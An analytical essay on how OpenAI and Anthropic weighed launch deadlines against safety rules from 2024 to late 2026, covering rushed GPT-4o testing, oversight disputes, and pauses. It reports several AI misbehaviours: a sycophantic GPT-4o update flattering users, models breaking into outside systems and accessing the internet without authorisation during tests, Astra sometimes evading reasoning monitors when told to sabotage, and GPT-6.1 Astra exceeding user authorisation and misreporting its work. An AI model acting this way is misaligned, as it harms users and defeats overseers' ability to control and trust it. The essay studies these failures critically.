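OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the first big test of its Preparedness Framework. The company had said it would not release any model it rated "high" or "critical" on any of the risks it tracked, which then included persuasion (a model's ability to change people's views or get them to do something). If the risks looked serious enough, the framework called for outside auditors and human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal.

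OpenAI wanted to launch a model before Google presented new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May, according to *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). Safety staff pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier models at their request, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

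Testers had nine days by this account and one week by the Post's. One source said that teams worked more than 20 hours a day. At that rate, nine days come to at least 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary working weeks, so the schedule cut the testers' working hours much less than it cut the number of days. But exhausted people miss things, and longer shifts don't help much when somebody needs a few days to think about a strange result.

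Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the launch. One person familiar with the process complained that the company planned it "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Companies often book parties early, so the invitation is better evidence of how firm the date was than of what managers would have done with a bad test result. In April, a representative of the preparedness team had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

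The team also spent weeks on rehearsals, paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to have evaluators ready in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. OpenAI would have had much less reason to do this without a framework, so the written rule seems to have governed the preparation, even though the launch date determined how long the testing lasted.

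OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but recognised that the launch had been stressful and promised to allow more time in future. The preparedness team's representative said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Many employees had expected the model to pass anyway, but were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

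Kahn and colleagues' sources say, contrary to OpenAI, that staff had not entirely finished or verified the testing by launch day, and that OpenAI went ahead on a preliminary assessment. Later, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o might rate "high" on persuasion, which would have ruled out its release. OpenAI replied that a flaw in the method had produced the higher rating and that "medium" was correct. It also said that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. That is weak evidence, because people don't necessarily notice when a model has persuaded them, and a period without visible harm can be falsely reassuring, as uneventful launches were at NASA.

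By OpenAI's account, the company compressed its testing but still followed the letter of its rule. If its staff left required tests unfinished, it broke the rule. The fallback plan could not have helped with persuasion, since it depended on testers finding a problem before the launch. An outsider with access to both sets of persuasion tests could probably determine which rating was right, but the answer would no longer affect a release, because the 2025 framework does not track persuasion.

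### Less time for testing

OpenAI released a preview of its next major model, o1, on 12 September 2024. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the pressure in this case came from investors. The company was trying to raise as much as $7 billion, and Sam Altman wanted to show that it still led the field. Many of Murati's teams thought the model was not ready, but Altman overruled them. The team that refines a model's responses after training, to make them safer and more helpful, was still working on o1 weeks after the launch.

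It is harder to say that OpenAI put the deadline ahead of safety here, because some of the objections were about the product being unreliable and no one has identified a written safety rule that OpenAI failed to meet. Two members of the board's safety committee said that OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously and released it safely, but they had overseen the process themselves, so their statement is not independent.

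The promise of more time does not seem to have lasted. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Eight people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper this account and also described the tests as less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 had received six months of testing, while some newer models received less than a week (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). One current tester called this reckless and said more powerful models required more caution.

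The comparison with GPT-4 probably overstates the change. That model was a large advance on its predecessors, and evaluators had to work out how to test it. A smaller update may need less work, and an automated test that took weeks to build can run again overnight. However, reusing automated tests doesn't speed up laboratory studies or the work of testers who look for weaknesses by hand, so a shorter schedule mostly means less of that testing.

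When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson referred it to the Preparedness Framework, which the company had just updated. The framework sets no minimum testing time, so OpenAI could cut testing from months to days without breaking it. Staff may not have known whether such a cut broke the framework. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

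### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later and published an unusually candid explanation.

The written rules did little to prevent this. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Other tests, such as those for deception, mainly tracked progress, and the launch process had no test for sycophancy, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's Model Spec, its description of how models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not made that principle a condition for release.

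OpenAI mentions no outside deadline. The warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. But the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version. OpenAI went with these results over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

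The trial was a poor check on sycophancy because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. OpenAI thinks that adding this training signal, along with other changes, weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also be rated well in a trial.

A small trial can also miss harm to a minority. Suppose flattery seriously harms one user in 1,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the harm would affect 500,000 people. A trial with 10,000 users would include only about ten such users, and some would probably have given the flattery a thumbs-up.

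OpenAI followed its procedure in this case, but the procedure was inadequate. No rule stood in the way of the launch, so none of the five outcomes for a conflict between rule and deadline fits well. The case also complicates the idea that written controls protect safety while informal ones give way to commerce, because the informal judgement was more cautious and OpenAI relied on formal measurements instead. Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict this, since staff could measure users' approval but not a tester's sense that something was wrong. The testers also bore the burden of proof, and reporting that something was "slightly off" was not enough to meet it.

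OpenAI then committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Testers' informal warnings now count formally in launch decisions, which could make testers more willing to object. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or how strongly, so a manager can still dismiss a particular doubt as too vague. If OpenAI delays a popular update mainly because its testers dislike it, that will show the new rule works.

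### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI had a release review process with its investor Microsoft well before it wrote the Preparedness Framework. Microsoft describes a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes date from 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was supposed to be reviewed before its first release or before either company deployed it in another product.

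In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said colleagues had told him that it contained GPT-4, then unreleased, and that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, according to a 2024 New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald.

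Microsoft's denial was wrong. After *The New Yorker* published an investigation in April 2026, the company confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. A month later, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified in court that the Indian release came before the board's review, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Microsoft's confident denial had stood for almost two years, which is a reason to give little weight to a similar denial about GPT-4o that no documents support.

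The test broke the rule, and Microsoft was apparently responsible, since OpenAI had reportedly advised against running it. But OpenAI made little of the breach. Jacob Hilton, a researcher there at the time, told *The New Yorker* that "it just was kind of completely ignored", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Altman spent hours briefing OpenAI's nonprofit board without mentioning the test, and one member, Tasha McCauley, heard about it only when an employee took her aside after the meeting. The rule resembled what Gouldner called a mock rule, except that some employees clearly took it seriously. The nonprofit board did too, and the breach was one of the warning signs that led it to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

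Altman has also been accused of misreporting what the joint safety board decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 he told the nonprofit board that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, another member of the nonprofit board, later learned it had approved only one.

The best evidence is Murati's, because she gave it under oath. In a recorded deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati now runs a competing company, which gives her some interest in the matter. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman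 to stay as chief executive in 2023 (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*), so she does not seem intent on removing him.

Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without any safety review, according to the Piedmont Exedra. Murati's answer does not establish that. A chief executive who wrongly says that a review is unnecessary has tried to bypass the release gate, but colleagues can still insist on the review. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its original structure, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened with the safety board.

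These disputes are better evidence that the approval requirement was weak than that deadlines overrode it. Competition may well have been the motive, but nobody has identified a launch date that a review would have delayed. The disputes suggest that required approval protects little if the person who wants the launch can also tell colleagues whether the requirement applies. Requiring a written exemption, signed by the lawyers and copied to the safety board, would have made it much harder to falsely claim that approval was unnecessary.

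### Warnings about monitoring in 2026

In the most recent case, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times. Months later, OpenAI models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing.

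The employees told the newspaper that no additional security measures followed the emails, according to its full report, which DT Next carries. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that managers had either dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but he acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. By then OpenAI had slowed some of its development and paused training of its most advanced models.

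Of these cases, this one has the clearest evidence that a deadline decided the matter, because the executives gave the deadline as their reason at the time. For GPT-4o, the evidence comes from people recalling events months later. The newspaper saw the messages but paraphrased the reply, so the executives may also have given a technical reason for thinking the monitoring was adequate. If so, that reason was probably mistaken, because OpenAI later reviewed its past tests and found cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

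It is less clear which written rule was at stake. The Preparedness Framework requires tests before a release but does not clearly specify how closely staff must watch a model during them. On that reading, OpenAI broke no rule in its framework. California's lawsuit alleges that the company had separately assured the public of constant oversight. If so, it may have broken a public promise. Either way, compression is the closest of the five outcomes, because the tests went ahead on schedule with less care than the people close to them wanted.

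A release gate can even add to this kind of pressure. Because the framework requires test results before a launch, each day testers spend improving their monitoring delays the launch by a day. The requirement protects customers from an untested model, but it also gives managers a reason to rush the tests, and testing a model that can attack other computers is itself dangerous. Requiring a named person to approve the monitoring before any test starts would address this more directly than adding another check at the end.

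Haste may not be the whole explanation. In July 2026, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's internal systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. No launch depended on that exchange, so people at OpenAI may have been inclined to treat security warnings as a nuisance even without a deadline.

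### Comparable cases elsewhere

The launch of Bing Chat is another example besides the Indian test. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, OpenAI warned Microsoft that an early version of GPT-4 could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers in the chatbot, and Microsoft launched it anyway in February 2023. Users soon found that it could give such answers. OpenAI was more cautious than Microsoft here, but it also had less to lose from delaying another company's product, so the episode is little evidence of how OpenAI treats its own.

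Failures at other developers are well documented, such as Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's missing report on Grok 4, but there is less evidence about the arguments before them. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. To know whether a launch date prevailed, we would also need to know whether anyone at these companies asked for more time and what the answer was.

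Comparisons between xAI and OpenAI are risky because far more is public about OpenAI's decisions. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Campbell in court, she accepted that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She is only one witness, and OpenAI stood to benefit from her answer, but if she were right, a count of known incidents would not reveal it.

### How the cases became public

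All of these decisions came to light through disclosures to the press, a lawsuit or a public failure. Employees described the GPT-4o tests to reporters, and Murati answered questions about the safety board because Musk had sued OpenAI. OpenAI explained the sycophantic update after millions of people could see the problem. The emails about monitoring reached a newspaper after the warnings had proved justified. If nothing had gone wrong, the emails might still be private, and the executives' decision would look like a sensible refusal to delay over a minor worry.

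Rushed launches look more dangerous than they are because outsiders are more likely to hear about the ones that go badly. Suppose companies rush 100 launches and five go badly. If outsiders hear about four of those five but only five of the 95 that go well, four of the nine rushed launches they know about (44%) will have gone badly, compared with a true rate of 5%. Outsiders could also underestimate the danger, because some harm from rushed launches may never come to light.

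Employees' willingness to talk has changed too. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the clause after the press reported it. The increase in accounts of rushed testing since then could mean that OpenAI became less careful, or just that former employees risked less by speaking.

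Delayed launches are even harder to find, because a successful delay leaves nothing to investigate and companies rarely announce dates they have already abandoned. Murati's earlier delays on behalf of the safety teams became public only as background in an article about a launch she did not delay. An auditor could correct for much of this by starting with every release a company had planned, including cancelled ones, and counting how often someone asked for more time and how often they got it.

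## Decisions in which work was delayed or a release withheld

The public mostly learned about rushed launches from leaks and lawsuits, but it usually learns about delays from the companies themselves, often while they are trying to win over investors or regulators. Their explanations therefore need as much checking as a denial would. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models or training several times between February 2025 and November 2026. A written rule required some of these decisions, but in other cases the companies waited when no rule clearly required it.

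### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make a biological weapon. The model was about to launch, rivals were rushing to release theirs, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed, a decision he called painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

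Anthropic's policy gave the team a reason to ask for more time. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons needed ASL-3 safeguards. If those were not ready, the company had to weaken the model, postpone the launch or find another stopgap. OpenAI's managers had refused a similar request for time before the GPT-4o launch nine months earlier. The difference may be due to the companies' rules, the people involved or the length of the delay. Anthropic also got a reassuring result, so it never had to choose between a long delay and releasing a model it believed to be dangerous.

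In May, Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below the same threshold, though it had not established that the model was above it either. Its written policy required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it, and Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May.

A written rule clearly required this restraint, but complying with it was a fairly small burden. The safeguards used some computing power and probably blocked some legitimate questions, but there is no public sign that they changed the launch date. Anthropic had expected to reach ASL-3 and had started strengthening its protections beforehand. It had also narrowed the security standard eight days before the release, which reduced what compliance required.

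Other explanations for the Opus 4 decision are fairly weak. Anthropic was not recovering from a recent scandal, and no American law required the safeguards. Caution may have appealed to some customers, but a company that wanted only to look careful could have reported that the model was safely below the threshold. It is much less clear what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had needed another six months.

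### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI published several dated statements that make its decisions about Astra in the summer of 2026 easier to follow. The company paused work that included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What its framework required |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, and some reinforcement learning for two weeks | No pause. Models rated High in cybersecurity needed strong security, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
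| 7 August | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Additional safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach Critical |
| 18 August | Was still holding its largest planned training run and many other workloads | The same, with no specific limit on the size of a run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security requirements | The same |
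| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release | A halt until OpenAI had specified Critical-level safeguards, then safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | Published information on the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for release |

The framework probably had little to do with the two-week pause. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the attack and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for slowing down, but its 1 September statement describes the pause as following the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in the days before the Astra announcement that the company was "consciously slowing down research" to improve security.

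Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, quotes a spokesperson who divided the delay in much the same way, saying that everything stopped after the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI then took extra time to make Astra safe. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. That seems fair for the extra time, since the framework required stronger safeguards for a model that might be Critical.

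OpenAI promises a halt for Critical models, but it apparently never stopped all work on Astra. On 7 August, it had concluded only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it let work continue wherever the stricter controls were in place. By the time it announced a definite finding, it had described its safeguards and judged them sufficient.

A strict reader could object that OpenAI was still working out its security requirements in August and should have stopped everything until it finished. The order of events may have an innocent explanation, since gathering better evidence takes time. But the wording lets a company avoid a halt by writing the standard before it confirms the danger.

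### Why OpenAI judged Astra safe enough

OpenAI argued for release largely by comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests using requests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In a simulation OpenAI based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

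These are large improvements, but they do not show that the remaining risk was small enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has separate systems for detecting misuse, so the true risk could be much lower. It depends a good deal on how well those systems work.

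One safeguard had also become weaker. At the launch, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade those monitors. A rule requiring every safeguard to be at least as good as before would have delayed the release. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" let OpenAI weigh this loss against the improvements elsewhere. That may have been the right decision, but it was a matter of judgement.

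### What the Astra delay cost

OpenAI has described "great cost and delays" to its research but has not given a total. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The large training run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back was a greater risk to later products than to the September launch.

The release came 27 days after the first warning about Astra. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion. If a better model raised revenue by 5%, each week of delay would cost the company about $38 million.

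OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, including the US government. Forlini reports that the company regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue, so the limit was a commercial sacrifice, although OpenAI planned to widen access later. The safeguards could also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

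During OpenAI's delay, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for chosen organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). But Patience (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra beat Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in most of the comparisons OpenAI published. OpenAI probably lost some sales because of the delay but kept its leading position.

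### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI denies the Financial Times report that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July, shortly before the Astra finding, but its account is consistent with much of that report. The company told TNW that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had also described senior staff taking responsibility for separate areas. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which corrects the site's original story, reports that the only change to the team is that Dylan Scandinaro no longer leads it.

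The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether these specialists still form a team. TNW points out that dividing the work could put risk analysis closer to the engineers who can act on it. But it could leave nobody with a view of all the risks, and make the people who judge a model more dependent on those who want to ship it.

If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI slowed Astra after losing the team most closely associated with its framework, which would be some evidence that the written threshold could affect a decision without that team's support. If OpenAI is right, the specialists were still doing the same job under a new head, and we can learn little from the episode about whether the rule depends on them. OpenAI has not publicly identified who made the August decision.

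### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between meeting that bar and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors. A model that keeps going despite obstacles gets more done, but it may also bypass a restriction that its user wanted to keep.

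Jain's published explanation did not mention a written threshold. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, not for how often a model exceeds its instructions. It requires safeguards against misalignment for models with High or Critical abilities, and a company can argue that a model is safe because it reliably follows instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra's failings would weaken that argument. But the framework is about severe harm, and OpenAI did not say that these failings could cause harm that severe.

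Two other rules may have mattered more. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said it had "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", and it may have applied a similar test before public releases. It had also promised in 2025, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the GPT-6.1 decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers, the kind of objection the promise was meant to protect. So a written commitment may well have supported the decision, but staff still had to judge what counted as good enough.

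Withholding the newer model cost OpenAI less than withholding its first Critical model would have, because the company could keep selling new products without it. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for only 25 days. The day after withholding the newer model, OpenAI (2026) added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

There were also good reasons to wait that had nothing to do with a rule. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work, so the product may have been unready. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed public information on two federal agencies' websites, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. That week, launching a model known to exceed its permissions would have been awkward. Because safety and commercial interest both favored waiting, the decision is only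 weak evidence that caution can override a deadline.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later. The release alone does not show whether engineers had fixed the problem or managers had accepted a lower standard. It would help to compare the two models on the same tests of whether they stay within their authorisation and report their work honestly. OpenAI had already updated some of its alignment evaluations by 22 September, so it could have run the same versions on both. If GPT-6.2 did much better without doing less of the work it was given, the delay led to a safer model. If the scores were similar, managers had probably accepted a lower standard.

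### Anthropic without a pause rule

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, but it held back models and training several times afterwards. For example, it limited who could use Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work. In June, it released what Axios called a safer version to the public, and Dianne Penn, a head of product management, said the company was "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #172* identifies the public version as Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards.

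Anthropic's remaining promises to delay would not have required it to limit access to Mythos, because they concern models that could automate AI research. Limiting access meant giving up some customers, but the company could still supply Mythos to chosen organisations and sell Fable to everyone else. The restriction therefore also divided the market in a way that could make money.

That summer, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. On 19 August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic as saying that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed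 its own pause less than two weeks later. If that pause did last several weeks, it had probably begun before the Axios report.

Pressure from staff may have contributed to both companies' pauses. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" suggested the pauses were a success for the letter. But the same incidents prompted both the letter and the pauses, so it is hard to know how much difference the letter made. Anthropic had started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, well before those incidents became public.

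Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable by outsiders, not ad hoc. A company without a rule can start or end a pause whenever it wants.

### The November delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, says the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. A CNN report carried by Scripps News adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

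Amodei described six weeks as substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote of "costly delays" in releasing models to both staff and customers. However, Anthropic had recently updated Mythos and Fable, so it entered the pause with recent products. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra 13 days earlier and could try to win customers while Anthropic waited.

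A written rule may have had some influence. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that compress two years of AI progress into one. That sounds similar, but the measures differ, and even crossing the threshold would oblige Anthropic to delay only if the policy's conditions about competitors were met. Amodei's remark about how close the American companies are suggests a clear lead is unlikely.

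Anthropic had announced earlier in November that it had activated part of its policy. But Amodei explained the training delay as holding the company "to a higher standard of safety", which sounds as if Anthropic chose to be more cautious than its policy required, rather than delaying because it had reached a threshold.

The old promise may still have been useful. As Karnofsky had argued when defending the rewrite, the prospect of a long pause can distort how staff judge their models. A six-week delay is much easier to accept, partly because nobody has to declare a model dangerous. The November decision is consistent with his argument, but also with that of the company's critics, who can point out that Anthropic chose a pause its business could withstand.

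### Scandal, regulation and unfinished work

Public scandal explains the summer pauses better than the November one. KTVU lists six disclosures between 21 July and 28 September, covering all four of the largest American developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused after serious incidents of their own. Amodei said that no specific incident had caused the November delay, and the latest event on KTVU's list was two months old by then. But California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack two weeks earlier, so the danger of another incident was still fresh in people's minds.

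The prospect of government action probably made it easier for OpenAI to be cautious in August, because a company loses less by holding back a dangerous model if it expects officials to delay it anyway. Developers knew from the suspension of Fable 5 in June that officials could stop a launch. In the week of OpenAI's first warning about Astra, the Trump administration briefed companies on a process for evaluating models before release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay.

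Anthropic seemed to be trying to bring about regulation. In June it released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, with an essay by Amodei, and in November Amodei called for blocking models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, which supports the company's claim that it abandoned its pause rule because it did not want to stop alone. The delay also made the proposal more credible. The New York and Illinois laws due to take effect in January do not explain the delay well, since they require frameworks and reports but no pause in training.

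Unfinished work is harder to rule out as a reason for the delay. CNN reports that Anthropic was using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety projects and to set up computing systems that would better protect model weights. If those systems were already running late, training might have slipped to January anyway. Anthropic's internal schedule from October would show whether managers had been ready to start training in November.

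### Whether caution paid

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, only 11 days after the company went public. CNN put its value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth roughly $200 billion to shareholders, probably far more than a six-week delay would cost. The timing of an earlier Anthropic statement had also attracted suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company's June call for developers to slow down came days after it had reportedly filed to go public.

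The rise in Anthropic's share price is limited evidence of the announcement's effect, because investors may have been responding to other news or to a general rise in AI shares. The price was also already volatile. Anthropic had reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then lost about a third of it. To estimate the announcement's effect, an analyst would have to subtract the movement of comparable companies that day and compare the remainder with Anthropic's normal daily swings, which are hard to establish after so few days of trading.

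Even if investors rewarded the delay, Anthropic may not have expected them to. Amodei called the delay a significant concession, and a newly listed company's shares could easily have fallen after it postponed its next product. But executives at both companies now know that investors can tolerate a short delay, which may make the next one easier to announce. An extension beyond January would be better evidence of Anthropic's priorities, especially if rivals had released stronger models by then and Anthropic's shares were falling.
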